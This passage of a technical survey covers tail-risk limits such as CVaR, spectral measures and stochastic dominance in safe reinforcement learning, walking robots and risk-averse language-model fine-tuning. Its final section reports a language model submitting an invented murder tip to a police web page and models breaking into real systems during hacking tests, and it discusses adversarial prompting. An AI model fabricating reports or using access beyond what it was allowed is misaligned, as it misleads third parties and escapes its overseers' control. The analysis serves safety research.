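In the navigation tasks, v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. As with a single kind of rare accident, the CVaR limit is then equivalent to a stricter limit on the mean. The navigation results therefore show what a strict limit on the mean can do, but they do not test a separate form of tail control. The speed tasks demonstrate tail control better because speed varies continuously. In those tasks, t settled near the upper quantile of the observed speeds, as the formula predicts.

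### Training under a spectral limit

Fixing thresholds first also makes it possible to limit a spectral risk measure of an episode's total cost. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that risk measures such as CVaR are not linear in the distribution of costs, so the convergence proofs for limits on the mean do not carry over.

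Their method approximates the weighting function φ by a staircase, which turns the measure into a weighted sum of the mean and several CVaRs, each with its own threshold. With weights w₀, w₁, … that sum to 1, the spectral measure is the minimum over the thresholds νᵢ of E[h(Z)], where

h(Z) = w₀Z + Σᵢ wᵢ (νᵢ + (Z − νᵢ)⁺/εᵢ)

For fixed thresholds, h is an ordinary function of the total cost Z, and its slope increases at each threshold. The limit on risk then becomes a limit on the mean of h(Z).

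The equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.05 has one threshold. For the three-outcome cost used earlier (0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02), the best threshold is 10, and h takes the values 5, 10 and 955. The mean of h is 0.90 × 5 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 955 = 24.4, which matches the earlier calculation.

The method solves an inner problem, which finds the best policy for given thresholds, and an outer problem, which searches for the best thresholds. This is a systematic version of solving the CVaR-constrained problem at several fixed values of ν and keeping the best result. Kim and colleagues prove convergence to an optimum in the tabular setting, where there are few enough states and actions to store in a table. Chow and colleagues had proved convergence only to a locally optimal policy. Kim and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee, although Borkar and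 Jain had given one for CVaR alone under restrictive conditions.

The proof does not cover neural networks. Kim and colleagues report that, in continuous control tasks, their method performed best among the risk-constrained methods that met the limits. McCarthy and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' linear form for WCSAC and ORAC in Safety-Gymnasium and CityLearn, because the original WCSAC can fail to find a policy that meets the limit. In the guarded maze, the linear form never found the long route, so they went back to the original form.

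### The claim of protection against changed dynamics

A robot's cost limit has to hold outside the simulator. By the dual representation, a CVaR limit of ℓ also keeps the mean cost at or below ℓ under any change that makes no episode more than 1/ε times as likely. Chow, Tamar and co-authors expressed this condition in 2015 as a limit on changes in the environment's transition probabilities. The product of the factors by which these probabilities change along an episode may not exceed 1/ε.

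Over a long episode, small changes at each step can add up to exceed this allowance. Suppose a robot slips with probability 1% at each of 1,000 steps, and a smoother floor raises this to 2%. An episode with 20 slips, the new average, becomes about 50 times as likely, while the allowance at ε = 0.05 is only 20. The policy may still meet its limit on the new floor, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also doesn't cover situations that never occur in training, such as a slope for a robot that has only walked on flat ground.

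Ying, Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the CPPO algorithm in 2022, make a second argument in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Changed dynamics move some probability from one next state to another, which changes the expected reward at that step by at most the probability moved times the difference in value between the best and worst states. Raising the value of the worst state narrows this difference. In the summary of this argument given by Zeng and Dixit (2025) in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, the CVaR of the return substitutes for the value of the worst state. The substitution is loose because a very bad state that the robot rarely or never reaches in training barely affects the CVaR.

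### A four-legged robot trained on flat ground

Zeng and Dixit tested this claim on a walking robot. They maximised the expected return subject to a lower limit on the mean return of the worst ε share of episodes. The return combined rewards for following speed commands with penalties for tilting, jerky movements and high torques. They used no separate safety cost, so a fall mattered only through lost reward.

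They built the constraint into PPO with two changes to Chow and colleagues' gradient. First, they applied PPO's limit on update size to the tail penalty too, so that a few terrible episodes could not dominate an update. Second, they estimated each return from a short stretch of walking plus the predicted value of what would follow. Thousands of simulated robots can then learn in parallel without waiting for episodes to end, but the predicted value is an average, so it hides bad outcomes after the stretch.

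The limit was not a fixed number. After each batch, they updated it to

new limit = 0.3 × current VaR + 0.7 × old limit

where VaR is the return below which the worst ε share lies. The mean of that worst share is normally below VaR, so once returns stop improving, the limit settles where the policy cannot meet it. The multiplier then tends to rise to its preset maximum, and the robot in effect maximises a weighted sum of its mean return and its CVaR. This resembles a spectral objective more than a constraint that someone could certify.

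The robots trained only on simulated flat ground, with random errors in the sensor readings and small variations in the joints. Training 2,048 simulated robots in parallel took about 15 minutes. At ε = 0.25, the method started more slowly than ordinary PPO but reached about the same mean return in the training environment. CPPO, which lacks the two changes, was unstable and slower.

Zeng and Dixit trained policies at five values of ε from 0.05 to 0.75, plus ordinary PPO, and tested them under eight kinds of disturbance that had not occurred in training.

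| Best policy | Simulated disturbances |
|---|---|
| Small ε | drifting speed readings, delayed commands, rough ground, random pushes |
| ε = 0.25 | changed friction, out-of-date sensor readings |
| Ordinary PPO | changed joint stiffness, a 20-degree slope |

With drifting readings and delayed commands, the policy at ε = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean and tail return of PPO. The paper's abstract gives this figure for unseen environments in general, but it applies to only two of the eight.

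The results support the claim that focusing on bad episodes in training can help in new conditions, though neither theoretical argument explains them well. Rough ground had probability zero in training, so the reweighting argument does not apply to it. A plausible explanation is that sensor noise already caused some stumbles on flat ground, and a policy that learned to avoid them walked more steadily elsewhere. The disturbance tests compared the CVaR policies only with PPO, so they do not show whether other risk-averse methods, or more varied training conditions, would have helped as much.

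### Physical trials and the choice of a risk level

Zeng and Dixit then ran three of the policies on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with 15 trials per policy on each surface. The grass was artificial turf with 11 cm soft cones hidden beneath it.

| Policy | Flat: reward per second | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
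| ε = 0.05 | 1.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| ε = 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

All three policies succeeded in every trial on flat ground. On the ramp, PPO was fast but lost its balance when a foot made unexpected contact. The policy at ε = 0.05 took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of trials. On grass, the same cautious gait kept the robot upright most often. With 15 trials per policy, the standard error of a difference in success rates is about 16 percentage points. The 40-point gap between ε = 0.25 and PPO on the ramp is therefore fairly convincing, while the 30-point gap between ε = 0.05 and PPO on grass is less certain.

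Since no value of ε was best everywhere, the robot chose among the three policies while walking. Zeng and Dixit treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns their payouts only by playing. After trying each policy, the robot computed a score for it:

average reward + √(2V log(3/δ)/n) + 3B log(3/δ)/n

Here n is the number of times the robot has used the policy, V is the sample variance of the policy's rewards, B is the range of possible rewards and δ is a small error probability that shrinks over time. The robot always used the policy with the highest score. The last two terms are large for a rarely tried policy, so the robot kept testing each policy until the evidence against it was strong.

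Within 5,000 time steps (about two minutes), the robot had settled on PPO for flat ground and ε = 0.25 for the ramp in all seven trials. On grass, by then, it chose ε = 0.25 in 53% of cases and PPO in 47%. It had stopped using ε = 0.05, the policy with the highest success rate on grass, because that policy earned the least reward.

Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this selection rule ignores risk and does not favour safer policies with lower reward. Adding a tail measure to the score would not be enough alone, because each use of a policy lasted only ten time steps, or a fifth of a second, and very few of the recorded rewards could include a fall. The robot also has to risk falling under the less stable policies to learn that they are less stable.

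## Language models fine-tuned against their worst responses

Developers usually shape a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model at the start of this stage, called the reference model. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that learns from comparisons of harmfulness. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, give its training problem as

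maximise E[reward] − β × drift, subject to E[Z] ≤ ℓ

where Z is the cost model's score for one response and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The worst responses overall and the worst to each prompt

An episode here is one response, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The environment adds no randomness during the response, because the next state is the text so far with the new token at the end. Z varies because users send different prompts and the model samples tokens at random. "The worst 5%" can therefore mean either the worst 5% of all responses, pooled across prompts, or the worst 5% of the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

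The pooled CVaR and the average of the per-prompt CVaRs can differ greatly, just as a robot's tail cost from each starting state can differ from its tail cost over all episodes. If 5% of prompts always produce a cost of 100 and the rest always produce zero, the pooled CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 100, but the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is only 5. If every prompt instead produces a cost of 100 with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise, both figures are 100.

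### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, maximise the reward of the worst responses. Their method, RA-RLHF, uses no separate cost or constraint. They trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to finish texts whose openings are often negative or toxic. In one task, the model should give a film review a positive ending. In two others, it should continue Wikipedia discussion comments or web text without toxic language. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers provide the reward.

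Each update starts with a batch of 128 prompts and one response to each. The algorithm uses the whole batch for the first 30 updates. It then discards a growing share of the highest-scoring responses, as in Greenberg and colleagues' soft risk, until it keeps only the lowest-scoring 40% for film reviews or 20% for Wikipedia comments. PPO updates the model on the responses that remain.

The CVaR gradient described earlier makes every tail episode less likely, in proportion to its distance from the VaR. RA-RLHF instead uses PPO, which compares each response with the critic's prediction, so a response in the tail becomes more likely if it scores better than predicted. With one response per prompt, the tail consists largely of responses to difficult prompts, so RA-RLHF is in effect close to ordinary RLHF with the easy prompts removed.

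| Task (GPT-2) | Reference model | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The table gives the mean score on difficult prompts, where higher is better. RA-RLHF also beat Quark, another fine-tuning method, and DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities during text generation. The gain on film reviews is the least certain, because scores varied widely across the three training runs. Chaudhary and colleagues selected the difficult prompts by scoring the text of the prompts alone, so these figures exclude vicious responses to polite prompts.

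RA-RLHF also scored higher on average than ordinary RLHF in the two comparisons with reported averages. On web text, the average over all prompts was 4.58 with RA-RLHF and 4.29 with ordinary RLHF. On film reviews, using the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the average was 1.24 with RA-RLHF and 1.01 with ordinary RLHF, and the scores on difficult prompts were −1.11 and −1.51, respectively. Each of these comparisons used a single training run.

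A method that optimises only the tail should not normally achieve a higher average reward than one that maximises that average. Ordinary RLHF had probably not reached its best result when training stopped. RA-RLHF may also have moved further from normal language. It raised GPT-2's perplexity on a fixed sample of film reviews from 44.3 to 47.4, meaning that the text became less probable under the model. More aggressive risk settings tended to raise both the reward and the perplexity. Comparing the two methods at equal perplexity would show how much of the gain comes from the focus on the tail.

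One film-review prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and ends with "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continues "was fantastic and I loved", which scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF. The classifier rewards the change of sentiment even though the completed review contradicts itself.

### Stochastic dominance over a reference model

Chittepu and colleagues keep the separate cost model and change the constraint. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the whole distribution of Z with that of the reference model's cost, Z_ref. The trained model is at least as safe in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

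P(Z > z) ≤ P(Z_ref > z) for every cost level z

or, equivalently, if every quantile q(u) of Z is no higher than the same quantile q_ref(u) of Z_ref.

Dominance bounds every spectral measure because each is a weighted average of quantiles with nonnegative weights φ(u), so it cannot rise if no quantile rises. The earlier three-outcome cost (0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02) can serve as the reference. A model that changes the probabilities to 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01 satisfies dominance, and its CVaR at ε = 0.05 falls from 46 to 28. A model with a cost of 100 in 2.5% of responses and zero otherwise violates dominance. Its mean is lower than the reference's (2.5 against 2.8), but its CVaR is higher, at 50.

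Dominance is a demanding condition, and many pairs of distributions satisfy it in neither direction. RAD therefore uses a softer constraint, built from two quantities:

gain = ∫ φ(u) (q_ref(u) − q(u))⁺ du

loss = ∫ φ(u) (q(u) − q_ref(u))⁺ du

The gain adds up the quantiles where the trained model is safer, and the loss adds up those where it is more harmful. Subtracting one from the other gives

ρ(Z) = ρ(Z_ref) − gain + loss

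RAD requires the gain to be at least κ. If the loss is zero, the spectral risk falls by at least κ. But the constraint does not limit the loss, so it does not enforce dominance.

Suppose the reference model's cost is 20 in 98% of responses and 100 in the other 2%. A trained model cuts the 20 to zero but raises the 100 to 1,000. With CVaR weights at ε = 0.05, the gain is 12 and the loss is 360. The model satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, although its CVaR rises from 52 to 400. Chittepu and colleagues state that the loss usually approaches zero by the end of training, but they report only the gain minus the loss, so the claim remains untested.

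A limit of this kind is also relative to the reference model. A model that dominates a harmful reference can still be harmful, whereas the constraint CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ sets the allowed level ℓ in advance.

### The optimal-transport objective

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. To compute the gain, RAD assigns a penalty of (y − x)⁺ to moving probability from a cost x of the trained model to a cost y of the reference model. The penalty is the distance between the two costs when y is higher, and zero otherwise.

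Suppose the trained model has two equally likely costs, 1 and 6, and the reference model has 4 and 5. Moving 1 to 4 and 6 to 5 gives an average charge of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Moving 1 to 5 and 6 to 4 gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The plan with the lowest average charge pairs the costs in order of size, so it pairs equal quantiles. Its charge therefore equals the gain with uniform weights.

Sorting the two samples would give the same number directly. The advantage of the transport form is that one can smooth it. RAD adds a small reward for spreading each cost over several destinations, and a standard procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm, finds the best plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. The smoothed gain has a derivative with respect to every quantile. The policy gradient then treats each response as if its reward were

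reward + λ Σᵢ φ(uᵢ) sᵢ × (1 if Z ≤ q(uᵢ), otherwise 0)

where sᵢ is the rate at which the gain falls as the i-th quantile rises. A response earns a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed.

This update has two weaknesses in the tail. First, without the smoothing, sᵢ is zero wherever the trained model is already more harmful than the reference, so those quantiles add nothing to the bonus. A very harmful response still misses the bonuses for lower quantiles, but responses with costs of 200 and 1,000 miss the same bonuses if both costs exceed every quantile that carries one. Second, the exact gradient of a quantile divides by the probability density at that point, but RAD omits this division because the density is unknown. Density is usually low in the tail, so the update gives extreme quantiles less weight than the exact gradient would.

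### Results on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Chittepu and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmfulness. They compared seven weightings with Safe RLHF, in three runs each. The CVaR weighting covers the worst 10% of costs, pooled across prompts. They set κ to 10 and the Safe RLHF limit to −10 because the reference model's mean cost was about zero.

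The table shows how often the cost model rated responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe. It also shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. In that test, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's response with Safe RLHF's and picked the less harmful one.

| Weighting φ(u) | Rated safe, BeaverTails | Less harmful, HarmBench | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
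| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Power, 3u² | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Wang, from insurance pricing | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear, 2u | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| VaR, 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% on BeaverTails, and the reference model scored 55%. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but lost about 9% of Safe RLHF's reduction in mean cost. It also won fewer comparisons on the helpfulness reward. One would expect this trade-off from a constraint on the tail. The power, exponential, Wang and uniform versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

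Safe RLHF used a learned critic and RAD did not, so a difference in their results could come from either the constraint or the algorithm. Comparing RAD's own versions avoids this problem. Moving from uniform to CVaR weights raised the share of safe responses from 92% to 97%, although the uniform version varied by about five percentage points between runs.

On HarmBench, Safe RLHF and every version of RAD clearly beat the reference model. RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF was clearest with the power and exponential weightings, but with CVaR it was smaller than the variation between runs. A win records only which response was less harmful, not by how much, so this test provides little evidence about how severe the worst responses were.

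### The risk level as an input

With both methods, a developer who wants a different tail fraction has to train another model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the tail fraction ε as an input along with the prompt. Training maximises the average reward of the worst ε share of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts and values of ε. Like RA-RLHF, the method sets no limit on the tail.

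The method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for rewards. A small network learns a threshold for each prompt and each ε, and the language model learns to reduce how far its rewards fall below that threshold. The original weights stay fixed, and training adds five sets of small corrections to the attention layers. Another small network converts ε into the proportions for mixing these sets. For Pythia-70M, this increases the parameter count by about 1%.

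Liu and colleagues trained at ε = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with 32 responses per prompt, and tested at the levels in between. The tasks were film reviews, web text and a set of prompts covering 19 kinds of harm. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst ones (the worst 13 at ε = 0.2).

| Model (Pythia-70M) | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
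|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF trained at ε = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at ε = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Higher scores are better, and the worst 80% is the closest measure to an overall average. The single risk-conditioned model nearly matched separate models trained for each risk level. Describing the desired risk level in the prompt, without training, gave a harm score of only 0.98 at ε = 0.2.

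An adjustable risk level is useful only if there is a trade-off between performance at different risk levels. The harm prompts showed almost no trade-off. RA-RLHF trained at ε = 0.1, the most cautious model, scored within 0.06 of the risk-conditioned model at every tested level. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so a developer could have used the most cautious model throughout. Film reviews showed more of a trade-off. On the worst 80%, the most cautious model scored 0.79 and the risk-conditioned model 0.90, though results varied widely between runs.

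The paper repeats the experiment with larger models, but their scores follow the small model's unusually closely. Training RA-RLHF at five fixed levels and testing it at four gives 20 harm scores for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 18 of these are exactly 0.11 higher than the corresponding scores for Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Scores from separate training runs on different models would not normally differ by an almost constant amount. Until someone explains or reproduces this pattern, the larger models' results add little evidence that the method scales.

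Liu and colleagues also prove that performance between two training levels is close to optimal if the model does well at both levels and the levels are close together. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the smallest ε in the range. Lowering that minimum from 0.1 to 0.001 would make the bound about a hundred times looser at the same spacing. At ε = 0.001, the tail is one response in 1,000, so training would also need far more than 32 samples per prompt.

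### Learned scorers, sampled prompts and attackers

| Method | Use of the tail | Tail taken over | Smallest ε in training | Test with an independent scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | maximised | all prompts together | 0.2 | none |
| Chittepu and colleagues | constrained relative to a reference | all prompts together | 0.1 | GPT-4o-mini, on HarmBench |
| Liu and colleagues | maximised | each prompt separately | 0.1 | Gemma 4 31B, on the test tasks |

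None of the three methods imposes the constraint CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ. The risk-conditioned method comes closest to having the parts needed to do so, since a developer could train its threshold network on a separate cost and multiply the tail term by λ. The tails are also wide. At ε = 0.1, the tail contains the worst tenth of responses, so it describes a model's common failures better than its rare disasters.

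Every method uses a learned scorer to identify the worst responses. Suppose ten responses in 1,000 are harmful and the scorer detects nine. If training removes those nine, the measured tail looks harmless, but one response in 1,000 is still harmful. Training may make undetected failures more common, because the scorer rewards them as safe. An independent scorer can expose some of these failures. In the Gemma test, models trained with RA-RLHF at the tested level and the risk-conditioned model won about equally often, with a slight advantage for RA-RLHF on the harm prompts. But that test measured only safety, and an evasive or meaningless answer can be safe.

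The scale of the scores is also a problem for CVaR, because an average of costs depends on their sizes as well as their order. Reward and cost models usually learn from comparisons, assuming that the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer one response to the other. A cost of 20 therefore does not mean twice as much harm as a cost of 10. Scale is less of a problem for dominance, which is unaffected by stretching the scale without changing the order of costs, although RAD's gain does depend on the scale.

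None of the three papers reports a test with human raters. Liu and colleagues suggest having raters score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but they leave this to future work. Such a test is feasible for the worst 10% of responses, but for the worst 0.1%, raters would have to read about 1,000 responses to each prompt to find one that bad.

The tail also depends on which prompts the developer samples. Chaudhary and colleagues chose Wikipedia comments so that 30% of the training set and 50% of the test set were toxic, so the worst 20% reflects their choice of mixture as well as the model's behaviour. By the dual representation, a pooled CVaR limit at ε = 0.1 covers any change in the distribution that makes no prompt-response pair more than ten times as likely. An attacker who always sends the same prompt from a set of 1,000 equally likely prompts makes it 1,000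 times as likely, so the limit does not cover this attack. An attacker can also repeat a prompt, and if it produces a harmful response 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

HarmBench is the only held-out set of attacks in the three papers. Each model received the same adversarial prompts, so the test does not show how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts the prompts to its weaknesses.

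## Rare catastrophic failures of AI systems: what a tail-risk limit can reach

In July 2026, Anthropic tested one of its language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out small tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, the model submitted an invented tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody forwarded the tip to investigators because it was marked as spam, and that the police learned of it more than two months later, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unintended action and describes their known effects as "minimal real-world impact".

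Although the false tip was not a catastrophe, it shows what a CVaR limit depends on. The limit could have discouraged the tip during training only if the cost function penalised it, the training episodes included something like it, and the training conditions resembled the later test.

A cost function based on the test instructions could easily have given the false homicide tip a cost of zero. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage of Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

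Four more serious incidents show why the conditions of training matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. If models are trained in a properly isolated simulation, breaking into the target harms nobody, so a cost that counts real harm would be zero in every episode.

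These incidents were also rare, though their rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought internet access was possible and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. If each incident had a cost of 1,000 and nothing else had a cost, CVaR at ε = 0.01 would be 2.1 for the first set and 0.0008 for the second. A designer therefore has to decide which episodes the limit covers before setting it.

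### One failure in a million episodes

Suppose a failure has probability one in a million and a cost of 1,000, and all other episodes cost nothing. At ε = 0.01,

CVaR = (0.000001 × 1,000) / 0.01 = 0.1

If other episodes have costs too, the failure still adds about 0.1. A limit of 25 therefore gives the agent almost no incentive to avoid the failure.

The agent will probably never encounter the failure either. The probability that 10,000 episodes contain at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of batches, the estimated CVaR is zero. If one failure does appear, it is among the worst 100 episodes, and the estimate is 1,000/100 = 10. The estimate is correct on average, but in any one batch it is either zero or at least 100 times too high. The designer needs about three million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

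A smaller ε or a larger cost raises the true CVaR, but neither makes the failure easier to observe.

| Tail fraction ε | Cost of the failure | True CVaR | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 episodes | Estimated CVaR if it appears once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 10,000 |

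A limit of 25 forbids the policies in the last two rows, yet 99% of batches would show no violation. Shrinking ε also makes the gradient noisier, as the comparison of CVaR with the Cantelli constraint showed.

A clean test can put an upper bound on CVaR if the designer knows the maximum cost of an episode. A failure with probability 0.0003 has a 5% chance of not occurring in 10,000 episodes, so a clean run rules out higher probabilities with 95% confidence. If no episode can cost more than 1,000, CVaR at ε = 0.01 is then at most 0.0003 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 30. Certifying a limit of 25 takes about 12,000 clean episodes. If an episode can cost up to a million, the same limit takes about 12 million.

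A one-in-a-million chance of failure matters because people use these systems at such a large scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with that chance of a harmful response, and so produces one harmful response a day on average. If the designer treats a whole day as the episode, and failures are independent, the worst 1% of days have an average of 4.4 failures. The CVaR of the daily cost is then about 4,400, compared with 0.1 for a single query. A limit on the daily total would therefore be sensitive to these failures, but each training episode would have to contain a million queries.

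### The extra range of a tail limit

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also object that a limit on the mean overlooks rare events with severe effects. A tail limit handles moderately rare events much better. For example, a failure with a cost of 1,000 that happens once in 500 episodes has a mean cost of 2, which is within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at ε = 0.01 is 200, which exceeds that limit. The agent can also learn from such failures, since about 20 of them occur in 10,000 episodes.

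If only the failure has a cost, a designer could get the same result by lowering the mean limit to 0.25. But if every episode also has an unavoidable cost of 5, no policy can meet that mean limit. A CVaR limit of 25 can still be met, and it allows the failure about once in 5,000 episodes. This is probably the best practical reason for a tail limit, since many useful systems have small costs that nobody wants to forbid.

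A tail limit also accounts for the severity of failures, as Majumdar and Pavone recommend, and for bounded changes in the probabilities of known outcomes. All these benefits require correct costs and a reasonable estimate of the tail.

### Costs with an infinite mean

Severe losses sometimes grow faster than they become rare. The usual model for costs above a high threshold u is the generalised Pareto distribution, which Gao and colleagues also use. Among the episodes that cost more than u, the share that exceed it by more than x is

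P(Z − u > x | Z > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the distribution is exponential, and for negative ξ the cost has an upper bound. For positive ξ the tail is heavy, with a Pareto index of 1/ξ. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite, and so is CVaR at every ε.

For example, suppose P(Z > z) = 1/z for every z above 1, which corresponds to ξ = 1. The mean cost is 1 plus the area under the curve 1/z from z = 1 onward. Each factor of ten, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds about 2.3 to that area, so the mean is infinite even though every individual cost is finite.

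A sample never shows this directly, because the average of finitely many finite costs is finite. In a sample of N episodes, the largest cost is typically about N, the second largest about N/2, and so on. At ε = 0.01, the estimated CVaR is therefore roughly 290 with 1,000 episodes, 750 with 100,000 and 1,200 with ten million. A designer with a limit of 500 who stopped after 1,000 episodes would probably approve the policy. The VaR, by contrast, is 100, and its estimates converge to that value.

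Even if real harm always has a maximum, CVaR depends on the maximum chosen, as with the capped costs earlier. In the example, a maximum of one million gives a CVaR of about 1,020, and a maximum of one billion gives 1,710. With a heavier tail (ξ = 2, P(Z > z) = 1/√z), the same change raises CVaR from 190,000 to 6.3 million.

Accident data are rarely enough to determine whether the mean cost is finite. The standard error of an estimate of ξ from k costs above the threshold is about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 20 severe accidents and a true ξ of 1, the standard error is about 0.45, so the data could hardly distinguish an infinite mean from a finite one.

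### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Deo and Murthy's earlier test showed that N observations reveal little about probabilities below 1/N without an assumption about the tail. Stanford University's lecture slides call a confidence level of 0.999 "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails. Extreme value theory supplies an assumption about the tail. For a wide class of distributions, excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. An analyst can therefore fit its parameters, σ and ξ, to moderately bad episodes and calculate the cost of much worse ones.

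If a share f of episodes exceed the threshold u, the cost level exceeded with probability ε is

u + (σ/ξ) × ((f/ε)^ξ − 1)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes have a cost above 50, and the fit gives σ = 10. The cost exceeded once in a million episodes is then 142 if ξ = 0, 315 if ξ = 0.2 and 1,020 if ξ = 0.4. With 100 excesses and ξ near 0.2, the standard error of ξ is 0.12, so the data are compatible with all three values of ξ.

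The method also assumes that the worst episodes come from the same process as the moderately bad ones. If the costs above 50 come from a robot bumping into furniture, the fit contains no information about a software fault that sends the robot down a staircase.

Gao and colleagues build this idea into training. Their algorithm, Extreme Value policy Optimization (EVO), repeats four steps:

1. It runs episodes under the current policy and uses their mean cost as the threshold.
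2. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the costs above the threshold, together with costs from earlier policies.
3. It calculates a chosen quantile of the excess and adds it to the mean.
4. It updates the policy within a small trust region, as CPO does, so that this sum stays below the limit.

The constraint therefore applies to a quantile, and the size of costs beyond that quantile matters only through the fit. EVO also replays experiences more often when their reward or cost is extreme.

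Gao and colleagues trained each method on Safety-Gymnasium tasks for ten million steps, with a limit of 25 and six random seeds. They report that in navigation, EVO quickly reached the permitted region and then had no constraint violations, with rewards similar to CPO's and better than WCSAC's. Each fit used about 20 samples, which was roughly what PointGoal1 needed, though ten were enough on PointCircle1.

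These results provide little evidence about catastrophes. Gao and colleagues count a violation when the average cost in their training curves exceeds the limit, and their theorem on "zero violation" also concerns the expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. Ten million steps make up about 10,000 full-length episodes, too few to test a probability of one in a million. The largest possible cost in these tasks is also modest, usually about 1,000.

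The fit is questionable because the theory requires a high threshold, and about half of all episodes can lie above the mean. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together.

EVO also distorts the tail when it reuses samples from earlier policies. Importance sampling normally changes the weight of each old sample, but EVO multiplies the cost itself by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. Suppose an old policy chose equally between two actions, both with a cost of 50, and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.8. The adjusted costs are 80 and 20. Their mean is still 50, but the fitted tail now includes a cost of 80 that never occurs.

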